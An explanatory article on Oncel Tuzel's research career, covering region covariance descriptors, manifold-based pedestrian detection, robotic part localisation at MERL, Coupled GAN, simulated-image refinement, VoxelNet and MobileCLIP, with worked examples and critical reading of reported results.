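# Oncel Tuzel's research career, from computer vision at Rutgers to machine learning at Apple

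## From Rutgers to Mitsubishi Electric: describing image regions by covariance

Oncel Tuzel is a machine learning researcher at Apple who trained in computer vision, the part of computer science that gets information out of images. They earned a bachelor's (1999) and a master's degree (2002) in computer engineering at the Middle East Technical University in Ankara, then moved to Rutgers University in New Jersey for a doctorate. The author biographies in *Pedestrian Detection via Classification on Riemannian Manifolds* (Tuzel, Porikli and Meer, 2008) give those dates and still describe Tuzel as a doctoral student. By then Tuzel had already worked with Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) in Cambridge, Massachusetts; a 2006 conference paper lists both the Rutgers and MERL addresses under their name. They were still at MERL on 16 December 2015, when they gave a keynote talk in Las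 Vegas on robots that pick parts out of bins (MERL, 2016).

The evidence for the later dates and job titles is weaker. The Org's *Oncel Tuzel*, an online staff directory entry, lists Tuzel as a Senior Principal Research Scientist at MERL who started at Apple in May 2016 and is now a Distinguished Engineer there. Tuzel's other listed roles at Apple include Principal Researcher and Manager. The MERL notice is consistent with that start date but does not confirm it. ML Anthology's *Tuzel, Oncel*, a bibliography page, lists 64 publications, the newest from the 2026 edition of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Almost all of the work has several authors, who share the credit.

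The vocabulary of the work changes over those twenty years. A feature is a measured property of an image point or region, such as colour or edge strength, that an algorithm takes as input. A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. Labelled data are training examples paired with the correct answers. Synthetic data are training examples made by a computer program or another model rather than collected from the world. An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers that a program can compare with others. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score and compare systems. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a fall from 95% to 63%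 is 32 percentage points.

The Rutgers work needs only the first of these terms, plus some geometry.

### The region covariance descriptor

To find an object in a photograph, a program has to decide whether two patches of pixels show the same thing. Raw pixel values are a poor basis for this because they change with the light and when the object bends. Histograms, which count how often each value occurs, are more robust, but a joint histogram of nine features with ten bins each has a billion cells. In *Region Covariance*, Tuzel, Porikli and Meer (2006) proposed keeping only how much each feature varies within the patch and how the features vary together.

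The program starts by writing down nine numbers for every pixel. Two are its horizontal and vertical position, and three are its red, green and blue values. The other four are the sizes of the first and second derivatives of brightness, horizontally and vertically. A first derivative is large where brightness jumps from one pixel to the next, which is to say at an edge, and a second derivative measures how fast that change is itself changing. Call the nine numbers of the k-th pixel z_k. For a rectangle with n pixels and mean μ, the descriptor is the covariance matrix

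C = 1/(n − 1) · Σ (z_k − μ)(z_k − μ)ᵀ

This is a 9 × 9 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show whether two features rise and fall together. Position is useful because its covariance with colour or edge strength shows where in the rectangle the colours and edges sit, although its own variance is the same in every rectangle of a given size. The table is symmetric, so only 45 of the 81 entries are distinct.

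The matrix doesn't record how many pixels went in or in what order, so the program can compare rectangles of different sizes. It also omits the mean, which helps when a scene becomes uniformly brighter but makes the matrices for perfectly plain red and blue walls identical. Tuzel and his co-authors knew that regions differing only in their means would match, but judged that this almost never happens in real images.

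Searching a whole photograph means computing this matrix for a huge number of rectangles, and the paper's second idea makes that cheap. An integral image is a table in which each entry holds the sum of everything above and to the left of that point. To get the sum over any rectangle, a program takes the entry at the bottom right corner, subtracts the entries at the top right and bottom left, and adds back the one at the top left. Paul Viola and Michael Jones had used the trick for face detection. It carries over to covariance because each entry of the matrix needs only sums:

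C(i, j) = 1/(n − 1) · [ Σ z(i)z(j) − (1/n) · Σ z(i) · Σ z(j) ]

Nine features require nine tables of sums and 45 tables of summed products. Once those 54 tables exist, computing the covariance of a rectangle takes the same small number of operations regardless of its size.

What remains is a way to tell how different two matrices are. The authors took a distance that Wolfgang Förstner and Boudewijn Moonen had published in 1999:

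ρ(C₁, C₂) = √( Σ ln² λ_i )

The λ_i are the generalized eigenvalues of the pair, the numbers for which λC₁x = C₂x has a nonzero solution x. Roughly, they are the ratios between the two matrices' variances along directions that are uncorrelated in both. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 4 in C₁ and 2 and 4 in C₂, the ratios are 2 and 1, their logarithms are ln 2 and 0, and the distance is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The ordinary Euclidean distance, calculated from the differences between corresponding entries, is 1.

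Measuring the first feature in units a tenth the size multiplies its values by 10 and its variances by 100, so the matrices become diag(100, 4) and diag(200, 4). The ratios are still 2 and 1, so the distance based on them is still 0.69, while the Euclidean distance rises from 1 to 100. Faulkner, Shehu and colleagues state the general rule in *A Study of the Region Covariance Descriptor* that replacing each matrix P with APAᵀ, where A is the same invertible matrix for both, leaves the ratio-based distance unchanged. This is useful for a descriptor that mixes pixel coordinates, colours and edge strengths, which have no natural common unit.

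### What the 2006 tests showed

To find an object, the program compares its covariance matrix with those of rectangles all over the target image, at nine sizes, and keeps the 1,000 best matches. It then compares those again using five matrices from overlapping parts of the object, ignoring whichever of the five fits worst to reduce the effect of anything partly blocking the object. A search of a 320 × 240 colour image took 6.5 seconds in MATLAB, and Tuzel and colleagues estimated that a C++ version would run 20 to 30 times faster. This part of the paper gives no detection rate, and its evidence for accuracy is a page of example pictures in which covariance finds the target and colour histograms mostly do not.

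The texture test, on the 112 textures of the Brodatz database, gives firmer evidence. Tuzel and his co-authors cut each image into four and used half of the pieces for training and half for testing. They dropped position and colour and kept five features, brightness and its four derivatives, so each matrix has 15 distinct numbers. The program took 100 random squares from every image, classified each test square by its five nearest neighbours among the training squares, and gave each test image the majority label. It labelled all but 5 of the 224 test images correctly, an accuracy of 97.77%.

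The best earlier method in the comparison, which used 48 filters and a 560-bin histogram, scored 97.32%. That is 6 errors on 224 images, so the covariance descriptor set the new record by one image. Tuzel and his coauthors also tested a simpler method of their own, separate histograms of the same five features, which scored 96.88%, or 7 errors. The descriptor's compactness is a stronger advantage than its accuracy, but comparing 15 numbers with 560 somewhat overstates it, because 15 numbers describe one square and the method stored 100 squares per image. Tuzel and his coauthors also report that it ran faster than the other methods, since it needs neither a large filter bank nor a clustering step.

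### Training a classifier on a curved space

Nearest-neighbour matching needs only a distance. Most learning methods also add, subtract and scale their inputs, so they need inputs from a vector space, where the results of these operations are still valid. Covariance matrices do not form a vector space. For example, subtracting diag(2, 4) from diag(1, 4) gives diag(−1, 0), which is not a covariance matrix because a variance cannot be negative.

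Covariance matrices with strictly positive eigenvalues form a Riemannian manifold, a curved space that looks flat close up and has a rule for measuring lengths. The Earth's surface is a familiar example. A flat map works well for a town but distorts distances across the globe, and flat approximations to the space of covariance matrices have the same limitation. The tangent space at a point is the flat space that touches the manifold there. The distance from the 2006 paper is the length of the shortest path along the manifold between two matrices.

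Tuzel, Porikli and Meer (2007), in *Human Detection via Classification on Riemannian Manifolds*, built a pedestrian detector on this idea, and the 2008 journal article extended it. The detector never tries to flatten the whole manifold. It uses many small maps. To carry a matrix Y onto the tangent space at X, it computes

log_X(Y) = X^½ · log( X^−½ Y X^−½ ) · X^½

With X = diag(1, 4) and Y = diag(2, 4), this gives diag(ln 2, 0), whose length in the tangent space is again ln 2. The tangent space preserves distances from X exactly but only approximates distances between other points, and the approximation worsens as those points lie farther from X.

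The learning method is boosting, which combines many weak classifiers and makes each new one concentrate on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. One round goes like this:

1. Compute the weighted mean of the pedestrian examples on the manifold.
2. Map all the examples to the tangent space at that mean, where each 8 × 8 matrix (this detector uses eight features and no colour) becomes an ordinary vector of 36 numbers.
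3. Fit a linear regression to those vectors.
4. Recompute the weights, so that misclassified examples count for more, and start again.

As the weights shift, the mean moves towards the difficult examples, so the next map is most accurate around them. Tuzel and colleagues acknowledge in the 2008 article that they have no proof that the mean is the best touching point. They rely on simulations with random matrices, in which no other point did better.

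The finished detector chains 30 boosted classifiers, which took two days to train. A window of the image has to pass all of them to count as a pedestrian, and the first five discard 90% of the windows without pedestrians. The test used the INRIA data set, which has 1,774 marked pedestrians in varied poses, clothing and lighting, and 1,671 images without people. At a false alarm rate of one per 10,000 windows, the detector missed 6.8% of the pedestrians, and the next best method in the comparison missed 9.3%. A dense scan of a 320 × 240 image covers roughly 9,000 windows, so this rate means about one false alarm per image of that size. The detector processes about 3,000 windows per second, so the scan takes about 3 seconds.

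Tuzel and his coauthors tested whether the geometry improved the results or whether any classifier would have done as well with these features. They trained one version that stacked the matrix entries into a plain vector and another that used a single fixed tangent space. The fixed tangent space version did better than the vector version, but both did clearly worse than the full method, which is good evidence for the central idea.

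The lead over other detectors was less secure. A quarter of the false alarms came from one image with a flower texture unlike anything in the training set. The 2008 article reports that a detector Payam Sabzmeydani and Greg Mori published in 2007 had miss rates 20 to 40% lower at the same false alarm rate, though it needed far more computation. All three authors' biographies list a best paper runner-up award from CVPR 2007, the computer vision conference where the first version appeared.

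Pedestrian detection was one part of a larger research programme. In February 2008 Tuzel gave a talk at Rutgers, with an abstract covering motion estimation, object detection and tracking (Rutgers University, 2008). Tuzel's dissertation, *Learning on Riemannian manifolds for interpretation of visual environments*, has the same theme. It starts from the observation that many quantities in vision, such as rotations, do not lie in flat space. It adapts mean shift, a standard clustering method, to such spaces and uses it to work out from noisy point matches how many objects are moving in a scene and how they move. It also derives a tracker that learns to estimate an object's motion, and extends a detector that works for one pose to work for many.

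### Limits of the descriptor

Tuzel and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that the covariance matrix tolerates large rotations and changes of illumination. Faulkner and colleagues, most of them at the University of Adelaide, later tested the descriptor more systematically. They took 2,387 studio portraits, altered each one in gradual steps, and checked whether a photograph's nearest neighbours were its own altered copies or other people's faces. The table gives their scores (mean average precision, in per cent, rounded) for the distance measure used in the 2006 paper and for plain Euclidean distance. The last two columns show the best result each measure reached with any feature set in the study's tables.

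| Alteration | 2006 distance, all features | Euclidean, all features | 2006 distance, best set | Euclidean, best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 71 | 9 | 95 | 53 |
| Blur | 7 | 13 | 17 | 67 |
| Noise | 13 | 30 | 30 | 78 |
| Brightness | 20 | 27 | 28 | 35 |
| Saturation | 15 | 47 | 29 | 81 |

The 2006 distance scores best only in the rotation row. The Adelaide group concluded that no distance is best in every case, and that adding or removing one feature can change the results drastically. With blurred images, for instance, leaving out the edge features nearly tripled the Euclidean score, from 13 to 38.

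Removing the red, green and blue channels from the full set left the Euclidean score unchanged in all five tests, and so did removing the first or the second derivatives. Those features probably have small values, which larger ones outweigh. So the Euclidean distance did have the units problem from the worked example above, but it still did well once someone had chosen the right features for it.

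The study also describes how the distance fails on grey photographs. Their three colour channels are identical, so at least two eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are zero and the distance, which uses a logarithm, is undefined. The 2008 detector avoids this by adding a very small multiple of the identity matrix. Faulkner and colleagues instead removed the redundant features, and found that distances then behaved erratically as a picture's colour faded.

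These findings don't overturn the pedestrian results, because the Adelaide tests used faces and simple matching, without a trained classifier to pick out the useful regions. But they are evidence against using the descriptor with a default feature list and distance measure.

### Finding parts for robots at MERL

At MERL the group worked on a more concrete problem, finding one metal or plastic part in a heap and estimating its pose (its position and orientation) well enough for a robot to grasp it. Colour and texture are little help with shiny, greasy parts, so the group used outlines. Chamfer matching, a method from the 1970s, lays a template outline over the edges in an image and averages the distance from each template point to the nearest edge. A cluttered bin nearly always has some edge nearby, so the method easily produces false matches. In *Fast Directional Chamfer Matching*, Liu, Tuzel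 and colleagues (2010) added a penalty for differences in direction, with 6 degrees of mismatch counting as much as one pixel of distance. They replaced the template's points with a few line segments and precomputed sums along each direction, a technique related to integral images. Testing one candidate position took 0.40 microseconds, 43 times faster than plain chamfer matching and 127 times faster than an earlier version that also used direction. On computer-generated heaps of industrial parts, the new method failed to find the right pose in 6% of cases and took 0.71 seconds per pose. Plain chamfer matching failed in 24% of cases and took 29.1 seconds, while the earlier directional version failed in 11% and took 65.3 seconds.

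*Fast Object Localization and Pose Estimation in Heavy Clutter* (Liu, Tuzel and colleagues, 2012) then applied the matcher to robotic grasping, using a camera that fires eight flashes in turn. The moving shadows reveal a part's true outlines despite any paint or smears on its surface. The system estimated a pose in under a second and grasped successfully in 94% of several hundred trials. It failed when the part looked much the same upside down or when another part covered the hole that the gripper needed, but a second camera on the arm caught every failure. *Voting-based Pose Estimation for Robotic Assembly Using a 3D Sensor* (Choi, Taguchi and colleagues, 2012, with Tuzel as third author) used a depth sensor instead, and pairs of points on the part's edges voted for a pose. That took about half a second, plus a tenth of a second to refine each candidate, and 338 of 344 pickups succeeded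 (98.3%). All six failures came from a blocked gripping point. Both grasping tests used one kind of part, a circuit breaker component, so the percentages show little about how the robots would do with other shapes. Both systems also relied on an exact 3D model of the part and on hand-designed rules, unlike Coupled GAN, an image-generating neural network that also dates from Tuzel's time at MERL.

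## Learning from simulated images and detecting objects in laser scans

### Adversarial training and Coupled GAN

Coupled GAN extends the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image, and another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between changing the discriminator's weights so that it better separates real images from generated ones and changing the generator's weights so that the discriminator does worse. This process, called adversarial training, needs no labelled data because the program can mark the images it generated as fake.

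Both steps use the same error measure. For a real image x and a generated image g(z), where z is the list of random numbers and f is the discriminator's output, the error is

−ln f(x) − ln(1 − f(g(z)))

A discriminator that gives the real image 0.9 and the generated one 0.2 has an error of about 0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both, the error rises to 1.39. Training steps for the discriminator lower this error, and those for the generator raise it.

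Liu and Tuzel (2016), in *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks*, used two GANs to produce matching pairs of images, such as the same face with and without glasses. Earlier methods learned from paired examples, which are hard to collect. Coupled GAN needs only two unpaired collections of images.

Both generators receive the same random numbers, and their early layers have identical weights. The early layers determine the broad content, such as which digit to draw, and the late layers fill in the details, so the two images share their broad content and differ only in details. Training never compares the two images with each other. When Liu and Tuzel removed the shared weights, the two networks produced unrelated images.

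One test paired handwritten digits with their negatives. Liu and Tuzel inverted the first image of each pair and measured the fraction of pixels that matched the second. Coupled GAN scored 0.967, while a single GAN with an input that set the type of image scored 0.778. The single GAN was drawing two different digits, so 0.778 is roughly the score for a complete mismatch. That score is probably so high because most of the pixels are background.

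The shared weights also help with domain adaptation, which is making a classifier work on a new kind of image without new labels. MNIST and USPS are collections of handwritten digits, and a classifier trained on one does poorly on the other. Liu and Tuzel used 2,000 labelled MNIST images and 1,800 unlabelled USPS images, and attached a digit classifier to the upper layers that the two discriminators share. It classified 91.2% of the USPS digits correctly, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 60.7%. This is a favourable case because both collections show the same ten digits. Liu and Tuzel expect the method to fail when two kinds of image share no high-level content. Many later image-to-image networks still adopted weight sharing, according to the survey *Comparison and Analysis of Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021).

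### Making simulated images realistic

A GAN that starts from random numbers produces images without labels, so they are of little use for training a network to measure something. Simulated images come with exact labels. A program that renders an eye sets the direction of its gaze, which even people find hard to judge from a webcam picture. But a network trained on rendered eyes learns details that exist only in the renderings, and then does badly on photographs.

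Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, kept the simulator and added a network, the refiner, that makes its images look like photographs. Tuzel is the third of the six authors, all at Apple. The refiner learns from unlabelled real photographs by minimising

−Σ ln(1 − D(R(x))) + λ · Σ |R(x) − x|

x is a simulated image, and R(x) is its refined version. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is refined (in Coupled GAN, it is the probability that the image is real). The first term falls as the discriminator classifies more refined images as real. The second term is the sum of the pixel differences between each refined image and its source, weighted by λ.

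Without the second term, the refiner could lower its loss by producing any realistic eye, including one that looks in another direction, which would make the simulator's label wrong. With only the second term, it produces slightly blurry copies of the simulated images. Tuzel and his co-authors started the training this way. To check the labels, they marked the pupil by hand in simulated and refined images. The refiner had moved the pupil's centre by 1.1 pixels on average, in an eye 55 pixels wide.

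The discriminator is also unusual because it classifies small patches of an image separately, and the loss adds up the results. When a discriminator classifies whole images, the refiner tends to exaggerate whichever features currently pass as real, which leaves artifacts. In the hand images, a whole-image discriminator left noise around the outlines, and real depth images do not have this noise. Using patches also means that one image supplies many training examples.

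The last addition is a buffer of old refined images. A discriminator trained only on the newest refined images stops recognising earlier fakes, so the refiner can reintroduce artifacts it had stopped producing. Half of the refined images in each training batch come from the buffer, and new ones then replace a random part of it. Without the buffer, artifacts appeared at the corners of the eyes, and a gaze estimator trained on the refined images had an average error of 12.2 degrees, compared with 7.8 degrees with the buffer. The error without the buffer was also higher than the 11.2 degrees from training on unrefined simulated images.

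Deciding when to stop training still depended on human judgement. Apple explains in *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Images*, a later account of the method, that the loss values were a poor guide, so the researchers stopped when the refined images looked like real ones.

### How much the refinement helped

The gaze experiment used 1.2 million simulated eyes from a program called UnityEyes and 214,000 photographs from MPIIGaze, a data set with difficult lighting. The table gives the average error on the MPIIGaze photographs. Its results for simpler fixes and for a network trained on labelled photographs come from the supplement to the conference version (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017).

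| Training images or method | Average error (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Simulated | 11.2 |
| Simulated, with noise modelled on the photographs | 11.1 |
| Simulated, adjusted to the photographs' brightness distribution | 10.9 |
| Simulated and real, both with brightness evened out | 10.2 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 9.9 |
| Refined | 7.8 |
| Labelled photographs | 5.4 |

Refinement removed a bit more than half of the gap between simulated images and labelled photographs, which simpler fixes barely narrowed. The comparison is rough because the figure for labelled photographs comes from a separate test that left out one person at a time. The refiner also trained on MPIIGaze, the data set used to test the gaze estimator. It trained without labels, but it learned how photographs from those cameras and in that lighting look, so the 7.8-degree result may not hold for photographs from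 elsewhere.

A larger training set also helped more when the images were refined. Using all of the simulated data instead of a quarter of it raised the share of estimates within 7 degrees of the truth from 62.3% to 64.9% without refinement, and from 69.4% to 87.2% with it.

The results of the hand experiment are less clear. It used depth images, in which each pixel records a distance, with 72,757 frames for training and 8,251 for testing. The network had to locate 14 joints, and its score was the share of results within 5 pixels of the true position. With the basic amount of data, training on simulated images gave 69.7%, refined images 72.4% and real images 74.5%. With all three camera views, which tripled the data, simulated images gave 77.7% and refined images 83.3%. The paper's claimed 8.8-point lead for refined images over real ones is the difference between 83.3% and 74.5%, so much of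 it comes from the extra data. Even unrefined images gave better results than real ones once there were three times as many. The simulated hands also copy the poses of labelled real frames, so the experiment used real labels indirectly.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested whether people could tell refined images from real ones. Ten people each labelled 50 real and 50 refined eye images. They were right 517 times out of 1,000, which is not reliably better than guessing. When the simulated images were unrefined, people were right 162 times out of 200. The eye images were 55 × 35 pixels, and small images are easier to make convincing than large ones.

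Shrivastava and colleagues point out that researchers had already used synthetic data for the body tracking in Microsoft's Kinect. Their newer idea was to improve synthetic images with unlabelled photographs. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) therefore gives the paper too much credit in describing it as one of the first to show that training on simulated images is possible. Apple notes that a well-known 2017 method for translating between unpaired images uses the same buffer strategy.

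### A best paper and Apple's first publications

The slides of CVPR's *Opening Ceremony* (2017) list the paper as one of two Best Paper Award winners. The conference accepted 783 of a record 2,680 valid submissions, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's first AI research paper wins prestigious machine learning award*.

It was also the first AI research paper Apple had published. Reisinger (2016) reported in Fortune's *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* that the company had previously banned its researchers from publishing, to keep secret anything that might go into a product. Apple announced the change on a single slide at the machine learning conference NIPS in December 2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2016), and the paper appeared later that month. According to Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016), the most likely motive was recruitment,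 since researchers want others to see their work.

The paper was a result of this policy, not its cause. It was submitted on 15 November, about three weeks before the announcement, so Apple had probably relaxed the rule internally by then. The company went further on 19 July 2017, when it launched a Machine Learning Journal with an article on the same method, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Machine Learning Journal* (2017). However, Reisinger noted in 2016 that Apple had not explained how it chose what to publish and what to keep secret.

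### VoxelNet: finding objects in laser scans

Tuzel's next well-known paper from Apple, *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017), deals with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A scan is a cloud of about 100,000 points, each with a position and a reflection strength. Standard detection networks expect a filled, regular grid like a photograph, but lidar points are scattered and thin out with distance. Earlier detectors usually summarised the points in each region with hand-designed features, much as the covariance descriptor summarised image patches. *VoxelNet* replaced these with learned features.

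The program first divides the space in front of the vehicle into small boxes called voxels. For cars, the space runs from −3 to 1 metres vertically, −40 to 40 metres sideways and 0 to 70.4 metres ahead. A voxel is 0.4 metres high and 0.2 metres along each of the other two sides, so the grid has

4 / 0.4 = 10 levels, 80 / 0.2 = 400 columns and 70.4 / 0.2 = 352 rows,

or 1,408,000 voxels. Even if each of the 100,000 points fell in a different voxel, about 93% of the grid would be empty. The feature-learning stage skips the empty voxels.

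The program keeps at most 35 points in each occupied voxel, chosen at random if there are more. Each point starts with seven numbers, of which three give its position, one its reflection strength and three its offset from the average position in the voxel. A small network layer with the same weights for every voxel turns these into 16 learned features. The program takes the highest value of each feature across the voxel's points and appends those 16 maxima to every point's own 16, so each point has 32 numbers that describe both itself and its surroundings. A second layer repeats the process with more features, and a final maximum reduces the whole voxel to 128 numbers. The order of the points doesn't affect the result, because a maximum is the same in any order.

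The program then applies three layers of 3D convolution. A convolution slides a small block of weights over a grid and computes a weighted sum at each position, so each voxel's new value includes information from its neighbours. The three layers reduce the 10 vertical levels to 2, and the program rearranges the result into a flat map seen from above.

The last part, a region proposal network, detects objects on that map. At each position it starts from two standard car-sized boxes, 3.9 metres long and 1.6 metres wide, at right angles to each other. For each box, it outputs a score for how likely the box is to contain a car and seven corrections to the box's position, size and angle. If the real car is 4.2 metres long, the length correction is ln(4.2 / 3.9) ≈ 0.07. Zhou and Tuzel trained all the stages together, so errors in the final boxes were also used to adjust the voxel features. They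 had fewer than 4,000 training scans, and added variety by randomly moving, turning and resizing the labelled objects and whole scenes.

They tested the detector on KITTI, a driving benchmark with 7,481 training scans and 7,518 test scans, according to the benchmark's page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*. The correct answers for the test scans are not public, so the researchers set aside 3,769 of the training scans for validation. The score is average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, their shared volume divided by their combined volume, is at least 70% for cars or 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. The table shows the 3D scores, in per cent, at the middle of three difficulty levels.

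| Object | Hand-designed features, validation | VoxelNet, validation | VoxelNet, official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 59.75 | 65.46 | 65.11 |
| Pedestrian | 40.18 | 53.42 | 33.69 |
| Cyclist | 36.07 | 47.65 | 48.36 |

Zhou and Tuzel built the hand-designed version themselves, with the same region proposal network and a similar number of weights, and concluded from its lower scores that learning the features is essential. But that version also used 2D convolutions instead of 3D, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from learning the features. VoxelNet's pedestrian result is also weaker than it looks, because the score fell by almost 20 points on the official test.

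VoxelNet also detected cars better than the best earlier detector in the comparison, which used a camera as well as lidar and scored 62.68 on the validation scans. *MVX-Net* (2019), which Tuzel co-wrote, added camera images to VoxelNet.

The paper's 2017 preprint reports a processing time of 225 milliseconds per scan, or about 4 scans per second, while the version published at CVPR, *VoxelNet* (2018), reports 33 milliseconds, or about 30 per second. Both list the same type of graphics card. Almost all of the difference is in the 3D convolutions, which take 170 milliseconds in the preprint and 1 in the published version. In *PointPillars* (2019), Lang, Vora and colleagues still used the slower figure and judged it too slow for real-time use.

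Their own detector, PointPillars, builds on VoxelNet but groups the points into vertical columns, which removes the need for 3D convolutions. It processes 62 scans per second. VoxelNet scored 65.46 on the car validation test in the table above. For the same test, Li, Jin and Sun (2026) report in *Dual Architecture Fusion Vehicle Lidar 3D Target Detection* that PointPillars scores 77.03, SECOND, a faster successor to VoxelNet, scores 76.48, and their new detector scores 78.33.

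## Compact image and language models for phones

### How CLIP matches images and captions

VoxelNet can find only the kinds of object that people labeled in its training scans. Captions on the web are a far larger source of training data and can describe almost anything. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used 400 million images and their accompanying texts to train CLIP, the OpenAI model that several of Tuzel's later papers build on.

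CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their captions and scores how well every image matches every caption. Training raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers the scores of all other combinations. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

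Suppose the image and text encoders each output only two numbers, and a photograph of a dog gives (0.8, 0.6) while a caption about a dog gives (0.6, 0.8). The score for the pair is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, which is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

| Caption | Text encoder output | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 91% |
| a photo of a cat | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 9% |
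| a photo of a car | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.0001% |

To get the probabilities, the program divides each score by a number called the temperature (here 0.07, CLIP's starting value), raises e to that power, and divides each result by the total for all three captions. The error is −ln 0.91, or about 0.1. If the photograph had shown the cat, the error would be about 2.4. Training also compares each caption with all the images in the same way.

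The same arithmetic classifies images without task-specific training. Someone writes one caption per category, and the program picks the category whose caption scores highest for the image. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50.

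### Storing the teachers' answers with the data

CLIP's encoders are large and slow for a phone, and smaller ones are less accurate. A common remedy is knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Those outputs contain more information than a label. If a teacher gives the photograph above 80% for dog and 20% for cat, the student also learns that this dog looks more like a cat than a car. But the teacher has to process every image at every training step, which takes a lot of computation.

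In *Reinforce Data, Multiply Impact* (2023), Faghri, Pouransari and colleagues ran the teacher model once and stored its outputs with the dataset, a method they called dataset reinforcement. For each ImageNet picture, they stored the teacher's ten highest probabilities on each of 400 cropped, flipped or otherwise altered versions. They saved the settings needed to recreate these versions rather than the versions themselves, so the additions took up only 61 GB. Training on the reinforced dataset raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points without extra training computation. They also found that the most accurate single models were usually not the best teachers, and that groups of four models worked better.

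Vasu, Pouransari and colleagues (2023), in *MobileCLIP*, extended the method to images with captions. Like the refined eye images of 2016, their training data came partly from another model. They began with 1.28 billion image-caption pairs from the web, where captions often say little about what a picture shows. A captioning model wrote five new captions for each image. Two large CLIP models then computed their encoder outputs for ten altered versions of the image and for all six captions. The student minimises

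(1 − λ) · L_CLIP + λ · L_distill

L_CLIP is the error from the dog example, and L_distill measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teachers'. The smallest MobileCLIP models were trained with λ = 1, so they learned only to match the teachers' probabilities.

The additions increased the dataset from 90 to 140 terabytes. One pass through a 12.8-million-pair subset took 1.3 hours on eight graphics cards, the same as ordinary CLIP training. The same pass would have taken 21.1 hours if the captioning model and the teachers had run during training. The 1.3 hours don't include the time needed to run those models once over the whole dataset.

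An ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time, shows where the improvement came from. Every row of the table uses the same standard-sized model and the 12.8-million-pair subset. Retrieval is the percentage of times the model ranks the right caption first for a photograph, or the right photograph first for a caption.

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Flickr30k retrieval (%) |
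|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP training | 44.5 | 41.8 |
| Synthetic captions added | 51.9 | 69.3 |
| One teacher's outputs replace the CLIP error | 54.5 | 66.1 |
| Stronger image alterations | 59.3 | 70.5 |
| Second teacher added | 61.7 | 72.0 |

Synthetic captions account for 27.5 of the 30.2 points gained in retrieval but less than half of the gain in classification. They don't replace real captions, though. With the full method, training on synthetic captions alone gave 49.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.4% for real captions alone.

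Vasu and colleagues report that their method makes learning up to 1,000 times more efficient. In one test, training on 1.28 million reinforced pairs gave an ImageNet accuracy above 55%, compared with about 6% for the same number of ordinary pairs. This comparison counts only the student model's training data. The two teacher models were trained on about 1.7 billion pairs between them, so the method saves data only for someone who already has such models.

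### Faster encoders and better teachers

The other part of MobileCLIP is the design of its encoders. CLIP's text encoder relies on self-attention, which compares every part of the input with every other part, so doubling the number of parts quadruples the number of comparisons. MobileCLIP combines self-attention with convolution, which uses only neighbouring parts and needs less computation. In a six-layer text encoder, replacing two of the self-attention layers with convolutions cut the running time from 1.9 to 1.6 milliseconds and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.1 points. Replacing all six lowered it by 3 points.

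The encoders also become simpler after training. Some layers have a side connection that adds the layer's input to its output, which helps training but takes time to compute. If a layer computes 3x and the connection adds x, a single layer that computes 4x gives the same result, so the program merges the layer and its connection before the model goes onto a phone.

In *MobileCLIP2*, Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) improved the training data and added larger models. The table combines results from both papers. Times are for processing one image and one text on an iPhone 12 Pro Max.

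| Model | Weights (millions) | Time (ms) | ImageNet (%) | Average of 38 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 150 | 14.8 | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| MobileCLIP-S0 | 54 | 3.1 | 67.8 | 58.1 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 203 | 15.7 | 76.0 | 62.3 |
| MobileCLIP-S2 | 99 | 6.9 | 74.4 | 63.7 |
| MobileCLIP2-S2 | 99 | 6.9 | 77.2 | 64.1 |
| DFN ViT-L/14 | 428 | 64.5 | 81.4 | 66.9 |
| MobileCLIP-S4 | 445 | 26.2 | 79.4 | 68.1 |
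| MobileCLIP2-S4 | 445 | 26.2 | 81.9 | 67.5 |

The equal averages in the top two rows are suspect. In both papers, these two models also have identical scores on all four retrieval tests, which would put OpenAI's model ahead of its own larger version on each test. Someone probably copied MobileCLIP-S0's figures into the row for OpenAI's model. The ImageNet scores don't have this problem, and on that test MobileCLIP-S0 is within half a point of OpenAI's model while taking about a fifth of the time. MobileCLIP-S2 is 2.3 times as fast as SigLIP-B/16 and has a better average, but it is less accurate on ImageNet.

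In small-scale tests for MobileCLIP2, a better-filtered set of web images raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.6% to 63.1%. Better teacher models then raised it to 65.4%, and a better captioning model raised it to 65.9%, though this last gain is hardly larger than the variation between repeated runs. Combining captions from up to ten captioning models brought no clear further gain.

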